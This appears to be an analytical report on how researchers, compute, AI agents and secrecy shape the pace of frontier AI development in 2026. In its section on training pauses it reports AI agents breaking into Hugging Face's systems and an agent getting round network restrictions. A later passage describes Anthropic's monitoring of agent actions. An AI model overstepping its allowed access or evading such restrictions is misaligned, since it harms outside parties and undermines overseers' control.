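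Anthropic may have succeeded because it attracted good people, but good people also join companies they expect to succeed. Axios found that some researchers want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies go public, and that top researchers care about access to compute and freedom to pursue their own approach. Some also worry that AI will automate much of their work and want to earn while they still can. An Axios source said Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has expressed concern about recruits who come for the money rather than the mission. If a company's compute and prospects attract researchers, it will have both better staff and better models, even if the compute causes most of the models' improvement.

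DeepMind lost some prominent people in 2026. In June, Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI and John Jumper left for Anthropic within a day of each other. Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed him. In August, Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, left after 27 years at Google to found a start-up called Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The same afternoon, Demis Hassabis said he would give up day-to-day control of DeepMind. Of everyone who left DeepMind's research and engineering roles in the preceding year, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

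Yet DeepMind may still be gaining people in the field where these losses look most worrying. Among those who left, 19.2 percent specialised in large language models and systems that combine text with images or sound, compared with 15.6 percent of those who joined. If two people joined for every one who left, DeepMind gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost, although Nolan describes this as a net loss. DeepMind has lost mostly experience. Of the 29 people Zeki counts as AlphaFold2 authors, 13 have left.

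We can't yet judge how these departures affected DeepMind's models, since many of the researchers left only months ago, and it will be difficult even later. Current and former employees told Nolan that people were leaving partly because they were frustrated with Google's position in the AI race and morale was sinking. Google's researchers had also been fighting over compute before Shazeer left. If DeepMind's next models disappoint, the departures could be a result of these problems rather than the cause of the disappointing models.

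### Losing people and losing equipment

Economists have looked for cases in other sciences where people or equipment were lost for reasons unrelated to how the research was going. In Germany, the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from universities in 1933, and Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings during the Second World War. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, compared how the two kinds of loss affected scientific output.

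Losing 10 percent of its scientists to dismissal reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run (a standard deviation measures how widely output normally varies). Losing 10 percent of its facilities to bombing reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the effect of the dismissals lasted. Dismissing star scientists did much more damage than dismissing others.

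It is less clear that stars make the people around them more productive. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, describe two of Waldinger's earlier studies on the same dismissals. Doctoral students suffered when their eminent supervisors left Germany, but the colleagues who stayed did not become less productive. A department could therefore lose a great deal just by losing the star's own work and not finding an equal replacement.

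Waldinger's ratio of four to one in favour of people over equipment would probably be much smaller in AI, and it might reverse, because AI research depends more on equipment. A theorist in the 1930s could keep working in a damaged building with a blackboard, but an AI researcher can't run experiments without chips, and frontier AI companies spend several times as much on capital per researcher as even the Apollo programme did. Still, *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) also concludes from earlier research that losses of facilities are easier to repair than losses of people, and its own data suggest that the loss of people explains most of the recent fall in Ukrainian research.

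More recent accidents suggest that the kind of equipment matters. In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) studied about a hundred fires, floods and similar disasters at research institutions in Europe and North America. They matched 244 scientists whose laboratories were damaged with 244 similar scientists elsewhere. The affected scientists published 16 percent fewer papers on average and showed no sign of recovery 20 years later.

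That lasting loss came from the destruction of specialised equipment and materials that scientists had made themselves. In a 2002 fire in Santa Cruz, for example, one scientist lost genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Scientists who lost only generic equipment, which they could buy again, were less productive for at most two years. Some in very old laboratories became more productive afterwards, presumably because they got newer equipment.

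Chips are generic in this sense. A company that lost a tenth of its chips could recover fully by buying more, though in a shortage it might wait a long time. An AI laboratory's specialised capital is its training code, carefully prepared data and records of past experiments. The company can keep copies of these, so a fire is a small risk. But a researcher who changes employers has to leave them behind and may achieve less until the new employer has equivalents. That could be one reason not to expect quick results from a hiring campaign.

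### When a star scientist dies

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied how the premature and unexpected deaths of 112 academic stars affected their collaborators. The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent on average and didn't recover. If a star had 20 collaborators, their combined loss would equal the output of 1 to 1.6 of them, on top of the star's own work. This is a substantial effect, but far smaller than a thirtyfold difference in productivity.

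Azoulay and colleagues compared different kinds of collaborator and found that the influence depended more on shared ideas than on working in the same place or being socially close. A poached AI researcher keeps working, so the field loses much less than it does when a researcher dies. For the old employer, the two cases are more alike, because competing companies keep their work secret and former colleagues can no longer freely discuss their ideas with the person who left.

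A later study of entire subfields, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), examined 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. It used a program that groups papers by topic to identify 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compared them with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive.

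After a star's death, papers in the subfield by former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison group. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Because collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers, the subfield as a whole published roughly 5 percent more, though the margin of error for that total includes zero. (The drop of 20.7 percent is larger than the 5 to 8 percent in the earlier study partly because it counts only papers in the star's own subfield, and some collaborators may have moved to other topics.)

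The new papers were disproportionately likely to be among the most cited, and most of them came from outsiders who had hardly worked in the subfield before. They wrote about its central questions but drew on newer work and cited the star less. Few of the stars could have used control over grants or journals to keep them out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that assess grant applications for the main American funder of medical research, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure.

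This suggests that a field can depend too much on its stars, since one person's judgement may keep others from trying different ideas. But Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to "big science", in which a few very large teams do nearly all the work because equipment is so expensive. Frontier AI looks much more like big science than like the life sciences, so when a star leaves Google, an outsider with a different idea can't step in and use its chips.

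Something similar could still happen inside an AI company. Senior researchers can influence who gets compute, which is more direct power than most of the 452 scientists seem to have had over their fields. If a senior researcher leaves, a team with a neglected idea may get enough chips to test it. This is conjecture, but if it is right, losing a brilliant researcher might not slow a company's progress in every direction.

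### When many researchers arrive

The closest natural experiment to a company hiring researchers is the arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the United States. Soviet and American mathematicians had worked in near-isolation from each other for decades and had specialised in different fields. After the Soviet Union collapsed, over 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Those 336 equalled only about 1 percent of the 29,392 active American mathematicians in the data, but they published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 7 for the Americans.

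Borjas and Doran compared Americans who worked in the émigrés' main fields with those who worked in other fields. The émigrés' share of papers rose from almost nothing to about 12 percent in the ten fields that had been most typically Soviet, but stayed below 4 percent in the ten most typically American fields. If brilliant new colleagues made everyone more productive, the Americans in the Soviet-style fields should have gained the most.

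Instead, they published less. An American whose earlier work overlapped perfectly with Soviet research published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose work was uncorrelated with it. That comes to 2.2 papers over 17 years, about a third of the average American's output in that time. They also became less likely to write a very highly cited paper, and the weaker ones more often moved to lesser universities or stopped publishing.

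The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the Americans' losses, but there is no evidence that they greatly increased the total. The émigrés did have something to teach. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when a Soviet visitor showed him a body of work that he expected would solve it. But the total was limited by the number of university posts and by how many papers other mathematicians could read. In the 1991–92 academic year, people from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13 percent of newly hired faculty, while 12 percent of new mathematics PhDs were unemployed.

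Compute could limit researchers at an AI company as academic posts did in mathematics. Suppose a laboratory can run five experiments a month and already has more proposals than that. If it hires two star researchers and gives each of them one experiment a month, the existing staff can run only three, 40 percent fewer than before. The laboratory still runs five in total, so it gains only if the stars' experiments are better than the ones they displace.

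The analogy is imperfect. Borjas and Doran counted papers and citations, and limited journal space may have kept those totals down even if mathematics advanced faster. AI companies can also create jobs more easily than universities can, so newcomers don't have to displace anyone, though they still have to share chips. A company that adds compute as fast as it adds people can avoid most of this crowding, but then it will be hard to tell how much of any improvement came from the people.

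## What adding AI agents to research staff has shown

Adding AI agents to research staff is another way to test whether research labour is short. Agents can write code, run experiments and analyse results, and a company can add them much faster than it can recruit people. If a shortage of labour were the main limit on progress, adding many agents cheaply should speed up progress markedly.

The test has two flaws. Agents code quickly but have less judgement than experienced researchers, so adding them is more like hiring junior engineers than top researchers. They also run on chips that researchers could use for experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A 100-fold rise means the share started at 1 percent or less, but it may now be large enough to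 matter.

### How much research agents do

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic rated its research and development work on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, and that more than 90 percent was at AL3 or above.

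None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL5 as the level at which an AI system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use. People at Anthropic therefore still have a part in all of the measured work.

Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. The share of work led by agents could also rise without agents taking over any of people's existing work. Suppose people do 100 tasks, and agents add 35 minor experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. Agents would then lead 26 percent of all tasks, but people would still do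 the same 100.

About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, or about ten for each of its roughly 3,000 technical employees. If the agents ran around the clock, they would do about 30 agent-workdays a day per technical employee. OpenAI's research organisation reported 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in the same month. The tenfold difference between two similar companies probably comes largely from differences in what they count as a running agent and whom they count as staff.

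OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities. Excluding failed tasks, over half of the agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours needed human help. Both companies measured themselves and gain from looking advanced, though they also have reason to avoid alarming regulators.

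OpenAI could run far more agents than it has researchers. Epoch AI estimated from 2025 data that the company had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch divided GPT-5's daily output, about 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), by the number of tokens a person processes in a working day.

It is hard to estimate how many human workers GPT-5 equals, and different methods give very different answers. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million workers. A second method uses the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a person an hour, which was between 100,000 and 1 million, and gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. A third compares OpenAI's chips with the computing power of a human brain and gives about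 100,000.

Even 400,000 digital workers would be 19 times the 20,900 research and engineering staff at the ten companies Zeki counted. But most of those tokens go to customers, whose payments OpenAI needs, and the estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do. A company could have millions of digital workers writing code and still have nobody to choose the experiments. The estimate therefore shows that routine research labour need not stay scarce for long, but it does not show that research has become millions of times easier.

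### Has progress sped up?

The reported gains are largest when people estimate their own productivity, and much smaller for most measures of what they produce.

| What was measured | Multiple of the earlier level | Who and when |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's estimates of their own productivity | About 12× | Anthropic, informal polls, October 2026 |
| Staff's estimates of their own productivity | About 4× | Anthropic, survey published April 2026 |
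| Technical workers' estimates of their own productivity | 1.4× to 2× | METR survey, published May 2026 |
| Lines of code added per engineer per day | About 8× | Anthropic, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
| Pull requests per developer | 2.09× | He and colleagues, 802 developers |
| Growth rate of model capabilities | 1.9× | Anthropic, since October 2025 |

Lines of code are a poor measure of progress because agents can write long programs that achieve little. Pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues check before accepting, are a more useful measure. In a study of 802 developers, the number of pull requests per developer rose to 2.09 times the baseline. But a developer can submit twice as many changes without making twice as much progress, especially if each change is smaller.

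Staff estimates are weaker evidence still. In a May 2026 review, METR judged that Anthropic's earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk, citing its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately. METR also considers the October polls very weak evidence. Employees put little effort into their answers, and a person who works 12 times as fast doesn't make the whole company 12 times as fast.

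The best evidence on progress itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Over 11 weeks, METR interviewed staff and had access to data on training, compute and unreleased models. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thinks the true acceleration could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

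METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It roughly estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The acceleration added 0.9 times the old rate, and 80 percent of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. METR's central estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's September report that it saw no sustained doubling of its pace attributable to AI, although headlines about a doubled pace seem to contradict that report.

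Other experts draw different conclusions from the same evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed the thought experiment about slow companies, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much", in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

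Outsiders can't properly check METR's work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors go faster. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, it receives free access to models from the companies it studies. It still criticised Anthropic, finding that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration.

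The size of the acceleration also depends on the comparison period. METR warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 20 percent higher than the rate METR used, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6 times. The index relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Agents probably help most with these tasks, so the index may overstate progress on other tasks.

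Epoch AI's own index shows much less of a change. The score of the best public model from any company has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at nearly the same rate over the past year. One reason for the difference is that METR's data include three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. An earlier estimate that excluded such models, in the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times.

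Adding unreleased models can also make progress seem to accelerate when it hasn't. Suppose a company releases each model four months after training it. If analysts use release dates for old models and training dates for new ones, the latest "year" will contain 16 months of progress, and a steady pace will seem to have risen by a third. The estimate of 1.7 times should be less affected by this problem, and it still suggests a substantial speed-up at Anthropic. Both indexes can be accurate if progress sped up at Anthropic but not among the leading models across the industry, which include those of slower companies.

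### Pauses in training

Companies also interrupted their own training several times in 2026, which makes the year's progress harder to interpret. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models close to release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI paused more training in September after another agent got round its network restrictions, and it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic suspended its riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

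These interruptions presumably made progress look slower than the companies' labour and compute would have allowed. When a developer shelves a model, the measured progress of public models is also lower, even if the developer has already made the advance. Anthropic's suspension overlapped with METR's assessment, so Anthropic's underlying pace may have been somewhat faster than METR estimated.

The pauses are less informative than they could have been, because the companies introduced new security rules at the same time and OpenAI gave most of the chips freed from Astra to other models. If a company had only stopped training, keeping its researchers and agents, and its progress had then stalled, that would have been good evidence that compute-heavy runs were essential.

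### What the speed-up implies about hiring

METR's result can give a rough idea of how much labour matters, if we know how much labour the agents added. Suppose that half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from growing compute and half from better methods. Compute did not grow faster, so for AI to raise the overall pace to 1.72 times, methods must have improved about 2.4 times as fast. In the Cobb-Douglas case, where labour and compute can partly replace each other without a ceiling, each assumption about the agents' contribution then implies a different gain from doubling the human staff:

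| Labour with agents, compared with people alone | Implied weight of labour | Gain from doubling the staff |
|---|---|---|
| 12× | 0.36 | 28% |
| 6× | 0.50 | 41% |
| 4× | 0.64 | 56% |
| 3× | 0.81 | 76% |

The less useful labour the agents added, the more each unit of it must have sped up progress. If employees are right that they are 12 times as productive, doubling the staff would speed up the development of better methods by 28 percent, close to the earlier estimates from AI research and budgets. If agents only tripled the company's useful labour, a shortage of researchers would limit progress much more than those estimates suggest. With METR's lowest figure for the acceleration, 1.3 times, and the 12-fold gain in labour, doubling the staff would add only 12 percent.

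This calculation mainly shows what companies would need to measure. It treats the work of agents and people as interchangeable, and assumes that agents did not take chips away from experiments. But it does show that labour can be important even when a large increase in it brings only a modest speed-up. A 1.7-fold acceleration is small compared with a 12-fold gain in productivity, but it is the largest measured effect that any recent change in AI research has had on a company's pace.

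### Why the gain is smaller than the added labour

Compute is one plausible explanation. Agents can prepare more experiments than a company has chips to run, and they use some of those chips themselves. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its view of these obstacles several times during the assessment and has no confidence in the conclusion. It also ruled out faster growth only in *training* compute, so more compute for experiments could still have helped.

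People who check the agents' work may also slow it down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the new constraint inside Anthropic and as an example of Amdahl's law, under which the remaining steps limit the gain from speeding up one step. If coding takes 40 percent of a project's time and agents make it ten times as fast, the whole project runs only about 1.6 times as fast. If people then need twice as long to review the extra code, the gain shrinks further.

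Automated safety checks probably cause little of the delay. An online monitor checks every action agents take on Anthropic's platform, usually within seconds, and in August it blocked about one action in 47,000. Each week the company flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work for a further automated check, and people look at about 50 of them. Reading and approving code takes far more of researchers' time, and coordinating many agents may too.

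Agents' judgement is improving but still uneven. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions with Claude's. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025. Models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. If that inability is the main problem, adding a few people with excellent research taste would help much more than adding more agents of the same quality.

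Finally, some of the gain may not have appeared yet. In six months, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's work to leading a quarter of it. A better method that an agent helped find in August may take many months to reach a finished model. If delay explains much of the gap, progress should keep speeding up for a while even if the company adds no more agents.

A randomised trial across teams could show which explanation matters most, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest using agents instead of people to reduce the cost. Compute would be the obstacle if extra agents helped only the teams that also received more chips, and people would be the obstacle if the agents helped only teams with plenty of experienced reviewers. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

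Better routine records would also help. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and how much of a company's research spending goes on capital rather than labour. Epoch AI proposes a standard list of research tasks, so that companies could separate, for example, "writing experiment code" from "deciding what experiment to run next". If coding sped up but choosing experiments did not, that would suggest that judgement is now the scarce skill. Public benchmarks can't provide this information, as Anthropic acknowledges, because they measure what a model can do rather than how much it speeds up a company's research.

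### Can the improvement sustain itself?

Agents could end the shortage of research labour altogether if each generation sped up the search for the next one enough. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration: progress that keeps getting faster even if the number of people and the amount of compute stay fixed. They reduce the condition for it to a product of three quantities:

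return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research compares how fast methods improve with how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that a model's score rises by about 6.5 index points for each increase of one in the natural logarithm of training efficiency. A one-point gain can therefore lead to another only if it raises research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent. That increase would eventually make training about 15 percent more efficient, which is enough to raise the next model's score by another point.

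Cunningham and colleagues think the real gain has been smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, agents had no clear benefit for engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Cunningham and colleagues consider that figure very likely an overestimate, but even if it were accurate, productivity would have risen only 9 percent per point, compounded. At that rate, each point of improvement leads to about 0.6 of another point, so the effect fades unless the company adds people or compute.

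The conclusion depends on how fast methods improve. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency rises 10-fold a year, not threefold. If research effort still triples each year, the return to research is about 2.1, and the required gain falls from 15 to about 7 percent per point. A gain of 9 percent would then be enough. The productivity gain may also be growing. Anthropic's staff reported twice the gain with their best internal model in October as with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the new model scored less than five points higher, the increase would exceed 15 percent per point, but only if the whole company's research effort rose as much as workers' reported productivity.

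Cunningham and colleagues also explain how a fast loop could stall. A shortage of people for the tasks agents can't do, compute to run experiments and agents, compute to train the models, or suitable data could weaken it. Agents may also improve only part of the process. If two necessary steps in training each use half of the compute, and agents make one of them ten times as efficient, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Even a perfect version of that step could at most double the efficiency of the whole process. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. It could produce impressive results on easily checked tasks but do little for broader abilities.

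In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement that a simple count of agents combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of compute. A simple model of labour treats a large enough number of first-year students as equal to a brilliant researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible because some tasks may be beyond any number of students.

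In his model, people concentrate on whatever AI can't do. At his assumed elasticity of 0.61, unlimited AI labour could raise research output about 2.2-fold if AI could do 26 percent of the tasks, 6-fold at 50 percent and several hundredfold at 90 percent. More agents would not get a company past these limits, but more capable ones would. Greater capability alone would also fail eventually, because a fixed number of chips would have to cover more and more tasks. (Anthropic's 26 percent isn't the same thing, since people still supervise that work.)

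Tadepalli estimates the returns to improvements in capability and efficiency, both of which must exceed 1 for progress to sustain its own acceleration. His estimate is 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he repeated the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the plausible ranges, progress sustained its own acceleration in 49 percent of cases, and efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent.

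How fast efficiency improves accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome. None of the cases in the fifth with the slowest improvement became self-sustaining, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out shortages of training or experimental compute, so 49 percent is probably too high if experiments are a serious constraint. It also holds the number of researchers fixed. Hiring could still raise the pace for a time, but if efficiency is indeed the weaker side, a company would gain more lasting speed from researchers who made its agents cheaper to run.

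## Coordination and communication within and between research groups

Anthropic's roughly 3,000 technical employees work alongside about 30,000 AI agents. Adding people or agents speeds up research only if the company can divide the work among them and combine their results. This coordination takes staff time away from research. Secrecy often prevents coordination between companies, so rivals repeat one another's experiments. The surveys of AI researchers didn't cover either problem, and the evidence comes mainly from simple models, history and other sciences.

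### Why large groups need structure

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, pointed out that the need for communication grows faster than the staff. In a group of n people, the number of pairs who may need to talk is:

n(n − 1) ÷ 2

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, since each person can talk to n − 1 others and each pair is counted once. Ten people form 45 pairs, 100 people form 4,950, and Anthropic's technical employees form nearly 4.5 million. If every pair had to talk for ten minutes a week, each person would spend an hour and a half on these conversations in a group of 10, more than 16 hours in a group of 100, and a full 40-hour week in a group of 241.

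Companies avoid this by dividing the work. If 100 people form ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk to other teams, the number of pairs falls from 4,950 to 495. But news from one team then reaches another only through two leaders, who may not realise who needs it. Division therefore works best when the teams' tasks barely affect one another. This is hard to achieve in frontier AI, because many teams' changes end up in the same model, and a change to the training data can alter which training method works best.

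Brooks is better known for warning that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because newcomers have to learn the project from colleagues who would otherwise be finishing it. This problem comes from growing fast rather than from being large, and frontier companies grow very fast. If a company doubles its research staff every year, roughly as Zeki estimates for OpenAI, at least half of its researchers have been there less than a year. At Anthropic's estimated rate, the share is at least 60 percent. But Brooks was writing about projects close to a deadline. Over several years, newcomers start teaching others, and at OpenAI agents have already taken over some of the troubleshooting.

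Large teams may also do a different kind of work from small ones. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). They called a paper disruptive if later papers cited it without citing the earlier work it built on. If eight later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both it and its sources, and ten cite only the sources, its disruption score is (8 − 2) ÷ 20, or 0.3, on a scale from −1 to 1.

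Papers by teams of 50 ranked about 70 percentiles lower in disruptiveness than papers by one person. The drop was about 50 percentiles for software projects and 30 for patents. Most of the difference remained when the same people moved between small and large teams, so who joins large teams doesn't fully explain it. But the measure may exaggerate the gap, because large teams tend to cite more sources. A longer reference list makes it more likely that a later paper citing the team's work will also cite one of those sources, which lowers the score.

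This is a reason for a growing company to keep some small teams, but not to stay small. The Transformer paper came from a team of eight at a very large company, which gave them chips that a start-up of eight could hardly have afforded. Turning an idea into a product also matters, and usually takes far more people.

### When rivals run the same experiments

Five laboratories each choose 10 of 100 possible experiments at random and keep the results secret. Each laboratory has a 90 percent chance of skipping any particular experiment. The chance that all five skip it is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so on average they run about 41 different experiments:

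100 × (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 41

The other 9 of the 50 runs are repeats. Real laboratories don't choose at random, however, and their researchers have read many of the same papers. If all five agree on the 20 most promising experiments and each picks 10 of those, they run only about 19 different ones:

20 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 19

| | Choosing from all 100 | Choosing from the same 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Different experiments in 50 runs | 41 | 19 |
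| Repeated runs | 9 | 31 |
| New experiments that a sixth laboratory would add with 10 more runs | 6 | 0.3 |

When laboratories think alike, hiring more researchers adds almost nothing to what the field as a whole finds out. It can still help the laboratory that hires them, because each laboratory knows the results of only its own 10 experiments. If the five laboratories shared their results, each would know the results of about 19 experiments without more people or chips. If they also divided up the experiments in advance, they could run all 20 promising ones and still have 30 runs left for less obvious ideas.

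Competition pushes laboratories towards the same experiments. *Parallel Research, Multiple Intellectual Property Right Protection Instruments* (Bulut and Moschini, 2005) describes a result from economic models of patent races, in which competing firms choose projects more alike than is best for society. A firm gains by beating its rival to a discovery even if the rival would have made it a week later. LeCun has similarly complained of a herd effect in Silicon Valley, but nobody has counted how often frontier developers duplicate each other's experiments.

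Some repetition of experiments is useful. If an experiment gives a misleading result one time in ten, and two laboratories run it with independent errors, both will be misled only one time in a hundred. But they have to compare results to catch the errors. When both keep their results secret, the field spends resources on the second run, but neither laboratory can use the other's result to check its own.

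Competition can also bring a success sooner. If five laboratories try different ways of getting a difficult method to work, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of succeeding within a year, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one will succeed. If all five would fail for the same reason, four of the attempts are wasted. Several attempts are most worthwhile when each is likely to fail and success would be very valuable, as when the Manhattan Project pursued both uranium and plutonium.

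### What companies publish

Sharing results would reduce duplication, but companies now share less than they did when Google published the Transformer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers needed several approvals before publishing and that some papers had to wait six months. The six-month embargo covers work the company considers strategic, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

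According to Xataka On, one current researcher doubted that Google would release the Transformer paper today. A six-month delay would not have changed much, since it took years for the design's value to become clear. Permanent secrecy could have held back OpenAI's first GPT model, but academics had already introduced attention, so someone else might well have developed the same design.

DeepMind also held back some results that would have made Google look bad. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says these included work in which Google's models performed worse, as well as research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Selective publication can do more harm than delayed publication, because outsiders see the successes but can't tell which approaches others have already tried with poor results.

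Other companies now disclose less in their technical reports. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and a breakdown of its training text. OpenAI left both out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, along with the amount of compute, citing competition and safety. The long documents that OpenAI and Anthropic now publish with new models deal mainly with tests and risks, and give competitors little help with training.

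### How knowledge spreads anyway

Researchers still carry knowledge with them when they change employers, and companies often hire from one another. A departing researcher can't lawfully take code or confidential documents but remembers which approaches failed. Rivals also learn from finished products, as DeepSeek and others did from o1, although OpenAI revealed little about how it trained the model.

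Open models, whose weights anyone can download, spread knowledge further. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. DeepMind's embargo is six months, so open models may reach the same level of ability before an embargoed paper comes out. But they may use different methods to do so, so the lag doesn't show how long any particular method stays secret.

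A four-month lag may put laboratories at a considerable disadvantage. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain in efficiency per year, a laboratory using methods four months old would need about 2.2 times the compute to get the same result. The factor is about 1.3 at the low end of Epoch AI's range and 3.7 at the high end. Secrecy accounts for only part of the lag, because developers of open models also tend to have less compute and would trail even if they knew every method.

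Secrecy therefore seems to delay the spread of methods rather than stop it. This limits the loss from duplication, but companies may still spend a great deal on duplicate experiments during those months. Secrecy also gives each company more reason to pay for experiments, because rivals can't copy every result at once. More openness would make better use of today's research spending but could reduce how much investors are willing to fund.

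### The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

A merger removes the commercial reason for two groups to keep secrets from each other. In April 2023, Google combined Google Brain, a research group it had started in 2011, with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014. Both had trained their own large language models, so Google had been duplicating work. Some of the duplicated work served as a check on results, as when Google confirmed DeepMind's result on compute-optimal scaling.

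The combined laboratory released its first Gemini model in December 2023. According to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), its Gemini 3 outperformed all rivals in late 2025 and led OpenAI to declare an internal emergency. In May 2026 Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised to release it the next month, but missed that date and another in mid-July. By August, Fortune judged Google's models uncompetitive with the leading American models on tests of intelligence and coding, and behind even some open Chinese models.

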